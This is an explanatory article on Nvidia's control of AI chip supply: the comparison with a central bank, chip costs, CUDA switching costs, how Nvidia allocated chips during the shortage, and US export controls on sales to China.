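# Nvidia's control of AI chip supply and the comparison with a central bank

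## What Nvidia sells, what a central bank does, and what a point of control is

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the chips that other companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2025, journalists and investors have called it the central bank of AI because almost every AI developer needs its products and it also finances many of its customers.

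People who compare Nvidia to a central bank mean different things. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia is the engine of the AI revolution* (2026), an opinion article, likens Nvidia's influence over AI to the Federal Reserve's influence over monetary policy, with computing capacity as the currency. The investor Paul Kedrosky's *Four Post-Noise Notes on Huang's Return* (2026) compares their financial roles. He says Nvidia stimulates the AI economy by investing in customers and letting them pay later. He adds that it has talked of putting a floor under the value of its chips, much as a central bank defends an exchange rate, and that under its chief executive, Jensen Huang, it convinced markets this support would continue. The largest figure in circulation, cited in Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026), is the data firm PitchBook's count of more than $750 billion in AI investments, financing deals and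 partnerships that involve Nvidia. That total is much larger than the amount of Nvidia's own money involved.

### One chip, from design to frontier lab

Nvidia's main product is the accelerator, or AI chip, which does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because it first made such chips to draw video game graphics. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia launched in 2024, is a useful example because the research group Epoch AI has estimated what each part of it costs.

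An Nvidia chip starts as a design. Some of the company's engineers work out the circuits, and others write the software that lets programmers use the chip. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia reported about 42,000 employees, 31,000 of them in research and development, and said that more than half of its engineers work on software. Nvidia owns no chip factories and pays other companies for every stage of manufacturing.

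Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then prints the circuits onto discs of silicon, called wafers, and cuts the wafers into small rectangles, called dies. The logic die does the calculations. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts it at less than 15% of the B200's production cost.

Memory costs far more, about $2,900 per chip. A processor that can calculate faster than its data arrives spends much of its time idle, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes, 2.4 times as much as Nvidia's earlier H100.

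Logic and memory are still separate at this point, and TSMC joins them for about $1,100 in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

Losses in packaging and some auxiliary parts bring the cost of making a B200 to around $6,400. This is Epoch AI's rough estimate, based on public reporting, teardowns and analysts' figures, and it covers the finished chip module but not the server. Epoch AI also infers that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the selling price after these costs, which would put the price near $32,000. The companies that make the chip would then share the other fifth, and Nvidia would have to pay for research and its other expenses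 out of its 80%.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products. Blackwell-generation GPUs are often sold as a whole rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet that links 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors, so a rack may be resold before anyone uses it.

Cloud companies come next. They supply a building, electricity, cooling and staff, and rent out the computing. The largest, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia took $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from a group that combines AI clouds with industrial and other corporate buyers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3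 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

The chain ends with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs commonly use Nvidia's hardware in a cloud company's data centre, so a lab can depend heavily on Nvidia without ever buying a chip from it. However, Google, OpenAI and others also design their own chips.

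A lab needs so many accelerators because training a model takes a great deal of computation and memory. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it processes a vast body of text and other data. If a training run requires, in round figures, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and one accelerator sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a single chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. To finish in 90 days, the lab would need roughly 13,000 chips working at once. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, also fills 2,000 gigabytes of memory, which is more than ten B200s can hold, and training has to store a great deal besides the parameters.

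The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so they need a very fast network, which Nvidia sells too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) says that training and running advanced models typically takes tens of thousands of chips. Two years later, Nvidia was advertising systems that link hundreds of thousands of GPUs to work as one computer.

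### Points of control and five forms of leverage

A point of control is a place in a supply chain where one actor can grant, refuse, price or set conditions on what everyone downstream (nearer the final user) needs. The economist Piyush Akimitsu argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply also controls the output that requires it. Nvidia's hold on a customer therefore depends on how few alternatives that customer has, and Nvidia is itself downstream of TSMC and the memory makers.

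Chips are easier to control than other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms and datasets, which anyone with a copy can easily share. Sastry and colleagues point out that because chips are physical objects, a supplier or a government can withhold them, count them and measure their performance. They add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they draw so much power, and that a handful of companies dominate several steps of production. Their paper addresses policymakers, but most of these properties are just as useful to a seller.

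A supplier can use its control of an input by raising the price or by restricting availability, and Akimitsu separates the two with a standard result from economics. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in tiny amounts, has a θ close to zero, so a steep rise in its price would barely change the cost of a chip, but a cut-off could stop production. Accelerators account for a large part of the cost of an AI data centre. If the share were one half, a 10% rise in their price would add 5% to the cost of the whole project. A supplier of accelerators can therefore put pressure on its customers through either price or availability.

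Five forms of leverage are worth keeping apart, since each has its own cause and they need not rise and fall together.

A seller has price leverage when it faces little competition and can charge far more than its product costs to make. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, so it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. A margin this high is consistent with market power but doesn't prove it, because a company with a much better product can earn one too.

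Allocation is a seller's decision about which customers get scarce chips, how many and when. It matters most when the seller keeps its price below the level at which supply would meet demand, because someone then has to decide which buyers go first. In November 2026, Nvidia was shipping its newest racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. A cloud company still waiting for them would have had only older machines to rent out. The list of recipients doesn't show how Nvidia chose them. In the extreme case, a supplier refuses to sell to a customer's rivals at all, which economists call foreclosure.

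Technical dependence persists even when chips are plentiful. Programmers write most AI software for CUDA, the platform Nvidia introduced in 2006 for programming its chips. Nvidia says more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools. A customer who switches to another maker's accelerator has to adapt and retest that software and perhaps retrain staff, so a cheaper chip saves money only if the difference in price exceeds the cost of switching.

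A supplier can also finance its customers. It can invest in them, lend to them, or give a guarantee (also called a backstop), which is a promise to pay a customer's lender or landlord if the customer does not. Fortune's *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it’s showing cracks* names OpenAI and CoreWeave as buyers that Nvidia has helped to fund. Such support can bring in more money than Nvidia commits, because other lenders and investors then put in their own. Kedrosky (2026) makes this point in *Five Post-Noise Notes on Nvidia* and adds that they also pull back when Nvidia does.

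The last form, use by a government, differs from the others because the leverage is not really Nvidia's. A government with authority over Nvidia can use the company's position for its own ends, mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to sell a product abroad. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The concentration of supply that lets Nvidia charge high prices also made it easier for the US government to intervene.

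### What a central bank does

A central bank is a public institution that manages a country's money. The Federal Reserve does this in the United States and the European Central Bank in the euro area.

A central bank's most basic power is to issue money. This money consists of banknotes and reserves, which are the balances that commercial banks hold in accounts at the central bank and use to pay one another. In most rich countries today, reserves are the larger part. The central bank creates them by crediting those accounts, without having to earn or borrow the money first. No private company can do the same in dollars or euros.

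This gives the central bank strong influence over short-term interest rates. A bank with spare reserves can earn interest by leaving them at the central bank, so it has little reason to lend them to another bank at a lower rate. A bank that runs short can borrow from the central bank, so it has little reason to pay another lender much more. The central bank sets both of these rates to keep the overnight rate between banks within a narrow range, and the rates on other loans tend to follow.

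A central bank also acts as lender of last resort. During a panic, it lends to sound borrowers whom no one else will fund. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at once and make loans that take years to be repaid. If enough depositors withdraw their money at the same time, even a healthy bank cannot turn its loans into cash quickly enough. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the English journalist Walter Bagehot advised lending freely, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest, and central bankers still cite his advice. A central bank's promise to lend is believable because it cannot run out of its own currency.

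Many central banks also supervise commercial banks. Their examiners inspect a bank's books and can order it to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Some countries, such as Canada, give this job to a separate agency.

All of these powers come with a legal mandate. The US Congress has instructed the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and its officials have to explain themselves to Congress. The Federal Reserve sends any leftover profit to the Treasury. Nvidia's directors answer to shareholders, and the company returned $28.1 billion to them in one quarter of 2026 through dividends and share buybacks.

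### A systemically important institution is something else

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, is systemically important even though it does not issue currency or set a policy rate. The term means that its failure would seriously damage the wider financial system or economy. Other banks have lent to it, companies keep their payroll money in it, and markets rely on it to complete trades. The Federal Reserve and other regulators supervise it, and because of this risk they require it to hold extra capital and plan for its own collapse. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 showed how quickly such damage can spread.

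A central bank supports others in a crisis, usually as a public body with a duty to do so, while a systemically important firm is typically a private business that may need that support. Nvidia could fit either description without fitting the other, and the two require different evidence. Its resemblance to a central bank depends on what it can create, set or rescue, and on whose instructions. Whether it is systemically important depends on who would lose money or go without chips if it failed or suddenly withdrew.

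Writers often conflate Nvidia's resemblance to a central bank with the harm its failure would cause. A guarantee adds to both, because it reassures lenders who would otherwise stay away and increases the harm that would follow if Nvidia could not pay. The French newspaper *Le Figaro* moved from one idea to the other in August 2026, in an article prompted by Nvidia's announcement that it would guarantee up to $100 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. 金融界's *担保方、贷款方和投资者，英伟达正在成为人工智能的中央银行* (2026) ("Guarantor, lender and investor: Nvidia is becoming AI's central bank"), a summary on a Chinese financial site, says *Le Figaro* called Nvidia the Federal Reserve of AI, conceded that it issues no money, and then reported that many in the industry see its role as increasingly systemic. Nvidia would have to find the dollars to honour its guarantee, whereas a central bank could create the money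 to keep such a promise in its own currency.

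## 2006 to 2024: how Nvidia came to supply most AI chips and to decide who got them

Jensen Huang and two other engineers founded Nvidia in 1993, and it spent its first thirteen years as a graphics company. An ordinary processor works through complicated calculations one after another, but a GPU does many simple ones at once, because a game needs a new colour for every pixel on the screen many times a second. Physicists and chemists also had problems that required many simple calculations, but to run them on a GPU they had to rewrite their equations as instructions for drawing pictures.

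CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006, removed that obstacle. Programmers could now write fairly ordinary code in a version of C and run it on a GPU. Nvidia built CUDA support into its gaming cards too, so a graduate student could try it on a card that cost a few hundred dollars. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said Nvidia lost money on CUDA for most of twenty years.

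AI researchers became Nvidia's most important users after 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the objects in photographs and get five guesses at each. Their program failed on about 15% of the photographs and the runner-up on about 26%. They had trained it in under a week on two Nvidia gaming cards, with CUDA code that Krizhevsky wrote. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can calculate the entries of the resulting table in parallel. The method did not require Nvidia's chips, but the working code ran on CUDA when other researchers copied the method.

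Nvidia then committed itself to AI, an effort it estimates cost more than $30 billion over a decade, according to The New York Times' *How Nvidia Built a Competitive Moat Around A.I. Chips* (2023). In 2017 it began adapting its GPUs to AI arithmetic, and in September 2022 it announced production of the H100, which has circuits designed for the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. By August 2023 the research firm Omdia put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales above 70%. A year later, Fortune (2024) put it at 90%, though the two figures may not measure the same market.

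### From chips to whole racks

In 2020 Nvidia completed its purchase of the networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion, after competition authorities cleared the deal. Mellanox was the main supplier of InfiniBand, a very fast network for linking servers.

The network matters because GPUs that train a model together must repeatedly pause to exchange results. Each one processes its own batch of data and calculates how to adjust the model, then all of them combine their adjustments before any can continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that the calculation takes 80 milliseconds and the exchange takes 20. A chip twice as fast cuts the calculation to 40 milliseconds, but the exchange still takes 20, so each step falls from 100 milliseconds to 60 and the system runs only 1.67 times as fast. A company that sells only the chip can't shorten the exchange.

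By 2023, start-ups that wanted to train language models were asking for H100s already networked with InfiniBand. Ethernet, the common alternative, was perhaps 15–20% slower for this work, according to Clay Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), an account of the chip shortage based largely on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders.

Nvidia had also moved from selling chips and circuit boards to selling complete computers. Pascal puts the price of a DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, at $460,000, including $100,000 for mandatory support. When Huang spoke to investors about "the Nvidia Hopper GPU" in February 2024, he meant a 70-pound object with 35,000 parts. Nvidia later sold whole racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, in which its own connection, NVLink, links the GPUs.

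A customer who buys only Nvidia's chips can, at least in principle, swap them for another company's, but one who buys a whole rack would also have to replace the network, the cooling design and the software that runs them. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recognized this early. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *Will Nvidia's AI dominance shake up the public cloud ‘big three’?* said that AWS refused to use NVLink because it would have given Nvidia too much control.

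### What it costs to leave CUDA

Engineers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and most of that code doesn't mention the chip, which makes switching chips look easy.

When a model runs, PyTorch passes each operation to a library, a collection of prewritten code, and these libraries are hard for rival chipmakers to replace. On Nvidia's hardware, cuBLAS multiplies tables of numbers and NCCL moves data between GPUs. The libraries consist largely of kernels, small programs that run on the chip itself, which Nvidia's engineers have tuned to the chip's memory and arithmetic units. A rival needs its own version of every library the model uses. The model won't run if one is missing, and a slow one can hold up the rest.

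A customer that switches chips must rewrite or retune any kernels it has written itself. Then it has to check that the model still learns properly, since small differences in how two chips round numbers can add up over a long training run. When something goes wrong, the engineers need to know whether the fault is in their own code. Huang stressed this in his interview with Patel, saying that developers want to be able to trust the large body of code beneath their own. He said that years of use had helped remove bugs from Nvidia's code, though he conceded that plenty remain.

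Other people's choices also make it harder to leave CUDA. Naveen Rao, who designed a competing chip at a start-up that Intel bought, told The New York Times that "everybody builds on Nvidia first". New methods therefore tend to reach CUDA before other platforms. Engineers learn CUDA because employers use it, and employers use it partly because they can hire those engineers.

Pascal's sources disagreed about how hard it was to switch to AMD's chips. One cloud executive thought that getting them to work might take two months, long enough for a competitor to reach the market first. A machine-learning engineer replied that this estimate was ten times too high, and pointed to published tests of AMD's MI250 by Rao's later company, MosaicML. Another executive asked who would risk nearly $300 million on 10,000 chips that nobody had yet tried at that scale. A retired chip industry professional doubted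 that AMD had many to sell. So even in 2023, software was only part of the reason customers stayed with Nvidia.

Much of the cost of switching is also fixed, so it weighs far more on a small buyer. Suppose switching costs $30 million in engineering time and each new chip saves $6,000 for the same work. The switch pays for itself at 5,000 chips. A start-up that needs 500 would spend $30 million to save $3 million, while a lab that needs 100,000 would save $600 million for the same $30 million.

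That calculation favours frontier labs, which write much of their low-level code anyway to get the last few per cent of performance. Patel pointed out to Huang that OpenAI developed Triton, a language for writing kernels that can also target other makers' chips, and that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's accelerators as well as on GPUs. He asked what keeps the customers who bring in most of Nvidia's revenue if they can replace CUDA.

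Huang replied that nobody knows Nvidia's chips as well as Nvidia does, and that its engineers often make a model run 1.5 to 3 times as fast by working on the labs' software. He added that most of the GPUs in the hyperscalers' data centres serve outside tenants, including tens of thousands of AI companies that want the most widely available platform. He called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and attributed its choice to the billions that Google and Amazon invested in it early on, when Nvidia was not in a position to invest. Patel wasn't convinced by the point about tenants, because the ones using most of the computing are themselves big labs.

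Patel, the podcaster, has the stronger argument about the labs. Faster models and expert help are good reasons to buy from Nvidia, but a rival could match them, and they don't prevent a lab from leaving. Anthropic's example shows that a frontier lab can do much of its work on other companies' chips. Dylan Patel, a different person who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, goes further. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of a 2026 interview, he argued that the CUDA moat "was never really about CUDA". But CUDA still ties many smaller companies strongly to Nvidia, because they can't spread the cost of switching over 100,000 chips.

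### The shortage after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as the H100 was arriving. Within months, nearly every large technology company wanted to train or run similar models. Nvidia (2024) reported data-centre revenue of $47.5 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, more than three times the previous year's figure, and it still could not fill its orders.

In August 2023, Pascal estimated the total demand for H100s at 432,000 chips, worth about $15 billion. He added up guesses for each buyer, such as that OpenAI might want 50,000 and the big cloud companies about 30,000 each. He warned that the figures were rough and that he had counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for its tenant. Waiting times are firmer evidence of demand. T0@st, in *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware* (2024), reports that waits of 36 to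 52 weeks became normal for servers with H100s. Microsoft began to list the supply of GPUs among the risks in its annual report.

Nvidia could not easily make more chips. Pascal estimated that an H100 took about six months from the start of production to sale, and the main bottleneck was TSMC's advanced packaging, which Nvidia did not own. To secure supply, Nvidia had made what SemiAnalysis counted as $11.15 billion of purchase and capacity commitments and another $3.81 billion in prepaid supply agreements. SemiAnalysis thought no other vendor had commitments close to that size. Rivals that had not booked capacity therefore had trouble meeting the demand that Nvidia could not.

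Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX business, disputed the word "shortage" in August 2023. He told VentureBeat that Nvidia was building plenty of GPUs, that the backlog was in other components on the board, and that some customers had planned badly.

The shortage eased and returned more than once. By early 2024 some buyers were reselling H100s they no longer needed, but that November CRN (2024) reported that both Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell, were in short supply. In September 2025 Nvidia said it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out*). In 2026 the rent on an H100, by then an old chip, rose 20%, according to Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress (cited in Duprey 2026, *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*).

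### Why a seller might ration instead of raising the price

In 2023 industry executives and analysts put the price of Nvidia's H100 at $15,000 to more than $40,000, two or three times that of its predecessor, the A100. Queues of up to a year suggest that Nvidia could have charged even more. In standard economic theory, a seller with too many buyers raises the price until some of them give up.

In a hypothetical example, Nvidia has 100 chips and a list price of $30,000 each, at which buyers want 150. Demand falls by 50 chips for every $10,000 increase in price, so at $40,000 buyers would want exactly 100 and there would be no queue. By keeping the price at $30,000, Nvidia takes in $3 million instead of $4 million.

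The $1 million that the seller gives up goes to the buyers who get the 100 chips. They pay $30,000 for each chip and could resell it for $40,000 to someone who missed out, so a place in the queue is worth $10,000. If the seller charged $40,000, a place would be worth nothing, because anyone willing to pay that price could have a chip. A seller who underprices can therefore decide which buyers get the $10,000 gain.

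If resale is difficult, losing a place can cost a buyer much more than $10,000. A buyer who values a chip at $55,000 loses $25,000 if Nvidia turns it down and it can't find another chip. Rationing can also send chips to buyers who value them less. In the example, the 100 buyers who value a chip most value it at $50,000 on average. If chips were handed out at random among all 150 buyers, the recipients would value them at $45,000 on average, which would waste half a million dollars of value unless the buyers traded afterwards.

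Huang told Patel that Nvidia forgoes the extra money because raising prices when demand jumps is bad business practice and he would rather be dependable. This makes economic sense, because a cloud company commits to a building and a power supply years before the chips arrive, and it would hesitate if it expected Nvidia to raise the price once the building was up. A higher price would also have given Google, Amazon and Microsoft more reason to develop their own accelerators. David Brown of AWS already told The New York Times in 2023 that Nvidia's pricing left "a lot of room" for competitors.

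Rationing also lets a seller choose its customers. An auction in 2023 would have favoured the few very large companies with the most cash, which would then have been in a stronger position to bargain with Nvidia over the next generation of chips. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Dylan Patel says Huang funds neoclouds to create a "multipolar world". Huang denies that he divides up the market on purpose. Any of these motives would lead to a price too low to clear the market and a queue, so the queue alone can't show which of them was at work.

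Queues also encourage customers to order more than they need. If customers needed 150 chips in total and Nvidia had 100, it could fill two-thirds of every order, so a company that needed 30 chips would order 45. Once everyone did this, orders would rise to 225, Nvidia could fill only 44% of each, and the company would still get 20 chips. Nvidia would also overestimate demand by half. One of Pascal's sources described a similar cycle in which scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, companies hoarded them, and the hoarding made them scarcer. Over-ordering gives a supplier good reason to ask customers what the chips are for.

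### How Nvidia says it fills orders

At an investor conference in September 2023, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described what Nvidia looked for in a buyer. HPCwire reported her remarks, and Climateer Investing's *Need Some H100 GPUs?* (2023) reposted them. A buyer needed a purchase order, and Nvidia wanted to know whether the buyer's data centre could handle the chips' heat and networking. HPCwire added that Nvidia screened customers for their plans and the kind of work they meant to run.

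Pascal's sources described a more selective process, in which Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation but would add to it if the cloud brought along an end customer Nvidia was keen on, such as a start-up with a strong pedigree. They said a large order with money up front also helped. Pascal also claims that clouds without rival chips did better, but he labels this as speculation.

In February 2024 an analyst asked about allocation on an earnings call. "We allocate fairly," Huang answered, and added that Nvidia tried not to allocate chips unnecessarily. He did not say what "fairly" meant. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, points out that Huang needed people to believe him because customers who suspected favouritism might over-order or turn to AMD. That September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that deliveries had become "really emotional"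 for customers, because their revenue and competitiveness depended on them.

He was more specific with Patel in 2026. He said Nvidia works out a forecast with each customer, but only a purchase order counts, and Nvidia fills orders first in, first out. If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first so that finished systems don't sit idle. He said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. He also denied a well-known story that Elon Musk and Oracle's Larry Ellison begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner took place, but that they "just had to place an order".

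*Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) offers a little evidence that Nvidia puts paid orders ahead of its own wishes. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Goldman that his teams wanted more GPUs and that Huang answered, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." This doesn't show how Nvidia chooses between two outside customers who have both paid.

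Huang's rule also leaves room for judgement, because somebody at Nvidia decides whether a data centre is ready and how much to promise in the forecast. Kress's screening and Pascal's extra allocations are hard to reconcile with a simple queue, although practice may have changed between 2023 and 2026. Outsiders cannot check, because Nvidia does not publish its order book.

Scarcity also gave Nvidia bargaining power over more than chip sales. In 2022 it asked the big cloud companies to let it lease Nvidia-powered servers in their data centres and rent them to AI developers, which would put it in competition with its own customers. Talks were still going on when ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips and the H100 was about to appear. The Information reported in 2023, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Microsoft, Google and Oracle agreed and AWS did not.

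The timing of the H100 previews doesn't suggest that AWS suffered for its refusal. AWS announced in March 2023 that its preview would begin within weeks. Google, which had agreed, didn't announce its own private preview until May, and both companies were behind a much smaller one.

### CoreWeave gets its chips early

CoreWeave had three data centres in 2022 and spent around $100 million on H100s that summer, before ChatGPT was released. In March 2023 Nvidia announced that H100s were generally available from CoreWeave and another small firm, Cirrascale. Microsoft offered them only in private preview and Oracle in limited release, according to the announcement, which TechPowerUp published. Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave the following month.

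Shilov (2023) reported in *Cloud Provider Gets $2.3 Billion Debt Using NVIDIA's H100 as Collateral* that CoreWeave borrowed the money in August 2023 and planned to spend part of it on more Nvidia systems. CoreWeave's revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft, which bought Nvidia's chips in huge numbers, also rented them from CoreWeave and accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue.

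Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023) repeated the common explanation that Nvidia favoured CoreWeave because CoreWeave, unlike Amazon and Google, had no plans to make its own chips. The New York Times also reported that Nvidia had directed cash and scarce H100s to firms like CoreWeave. Huang partly confirmed the favouritism when he told Patel: "If we didn't help CoreWeave exist, they would not exist." He presented this as help for companies that came to Nvidia with a business plan.

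The early deliveries may have a more innocent explanation. CoreWeave ordered before the rush, so it would have been near the front of a first-come, first-served queue. It could also install hardware quickly, which Huang's rule about readiness would favour. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1* (2025) reports that the company later told investors it could have new chips running within two weeks of receiving them. CoreWeave also did not take most of the supply. In The Next Platform's *The “Hopper” GPU Compute Ramp Finally Starts*, Nvidia's Ian Buck said that the majority of Hopper GPUs were going to the large cloud companies.

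The order date can explain why Nvidia supplied CoreWeave early, in March 2023. It explains less well why Nvidia kept supplying it so generously through the worst of the shortage, when Pascal estimated that CoreWeave had booked 35,000–40,000 H100s and Google's cloud about 25,000. Together with the investment and Huang's later remarks, this generous supply is good evidence that Nvidia used its discretion to help build up a new kind of customer. Nvidia later supported such firms with much larger investments and guarantees.

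### Did Nvidia punish customers who looked elsewhere?

Nvidia was also accused of punishing customers for talking to competitors, which is more serious than choosing whom to help. Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the rival chipmaker Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that many potential customers would deny having met Groq if Nvidia asked. He said they had to pay Nvidia a year in advance and feared that their deliveries might be delayed without explanation if Nvidia found out. Nvidia said it tried to allocate supply fairly and helped waiting customers find cloud capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers* (2024), which summarised the story, noted that Groq had an interest in the matter and that it was unclear whether any proof existed.

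TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Accused of Acting as "GPU Cartel" and Controlling Supply* (2024) reported that Scott Herkelman, a former AMD executive, backed Ross up and said that what Ross described happened more often than people expected. BTW Media reported that Herkelman had run Nvidia's GeForce gaming business from 2012 to 2015 and AMD's graphics card business from 2016 to 2023, and that Nvidia denied the allegations. Herkelman knew the industry well, but his career had been in graphics cards, and he too had worked for a competitor.

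Neither man named a customer, an order or a delayed shipment. Proving retaliation would require delivery records showing that a customer's shipments were delayed after Nvidia learned of its dealings with a rival, while similar customers' shipments were not. Nobody had published such records by the end of 2024. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross, according to Sacra's *Groq's differentiation threatened by Nvidia*.

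Nvidia kept selling huge quantities of chips to Google, Amazon and Microsoft while all three were openly developing accelerators of their own, which counts against the accusation. But Fortune reported that four data-centre clients accounted for nearly half of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, and Nvidia could hardly afford to punish buyers of that size. Its treatment of them therefore tells us little about how it would have treated a smaller company, which had no such protection.

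Fear can influence customers even if Nvidia never punished anyone. In the invented example, suppose a company has 100 chips on order and each place in the queue is worth $10,000. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will lose all of its places for meeting a rival of Nvidia, the meeting has an expected cost of $100,000, or more if a data centre would sit idle without the chips. To win the company's business, the rival has to offer a discount that at least covers that cost. Customers could also have a reason to buy more from Nvidia. An analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Nvidia's Hopper is hot* gave the hope of priority for Blackwell as a reason to buy more Hopper chips. Nvidia would have weakened the incentives to avoid rivals and to buy extra chips if it had published the rules of the queue. In August 2023 The New York Times reported that Nvidia did not discuss its allocation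 policies, and the criteria that Kress described a few weeks later were general.

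## 2022 to January 2025: export controls turn chip supply into an instrument of government

In October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese buyers. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that decides which sales abroad need a licence. The Bureau justified the rule on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military planning and to monitor its own people.

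The government could do this with a single rule because so few companies supplied the chips, and Nvidia and rivals such as AMD and Intel are American. If there had been good suppliers in many countries, an American ban would mostly have sent Chinese buyers elsewhere. TSMC is Taiwanese, but the Bureau reached it with a foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC depends on American tools, so a Chinese company could not legally get round the ban by designing an equivalent chip and paying TSMC to make it.

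### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

The Bureau had to state in numbers which chips counted as advanced. It chose two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both.

One test measured arithmetic speed by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the multiplication puts both on one scale. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The Bureau later named this measure total processing performance (TPP).

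The other test was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting connections to memory. The limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s).

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives the chip a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Its link runs at exactly 600 GB/s. The data sheet also lists 624 trillion operations a second, but the Bureau does not count the higher figure because the chip reaches it only by skipping zeros in suitable tables of numbers. The H100, at about 989 trillion operations a second, has a TPP of roughly 15,800 and a 900 GB/s link. Nvidia now needed a licence to sell either chip to China, and the Bureau's policy was to refuse most applications.

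Nvidia responded by slowing the link. The A800 and H800, the versions of the two chips that it made for China, exchanged data at 400 GB/s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for the US Congress. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300 GB/s for the H800, also well under the limit. Nvidia did not reduce the chips' processing performance, so the H800 had more than three times the threshold TPP, but it was still legal to export because of its slower link.

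The Bureau had good reason to care about the link, since a slow exchange of results delays training, but a slower link may not add enough delay to matter. In the earlier invented example, the chips spent 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 exchanging results. If they were H100s and the whole exchange ran over this link, cutting the link to 400 GB/s would lengthen the exchange to 45 milliseconds and the step from 100 to 125. A lab could make up most of the difference with about a quarter more chips, or with software that overlaps the calculation and the exchange.

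CSIS argues that the Bureau overrated the link as a bottleneck and underrated how far a buyer could get with many weaker chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later provided evidence for this view. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* says DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which surprised many American policymakers, largely on Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked its sale.

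### October 2023: the limit moves down

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test, so the TPP limit of 4,800 applied by itself and covered both the A800 and the H800. The Bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that without this measure, a customer could buy a larger number of smaller chips that were just as powerful together.

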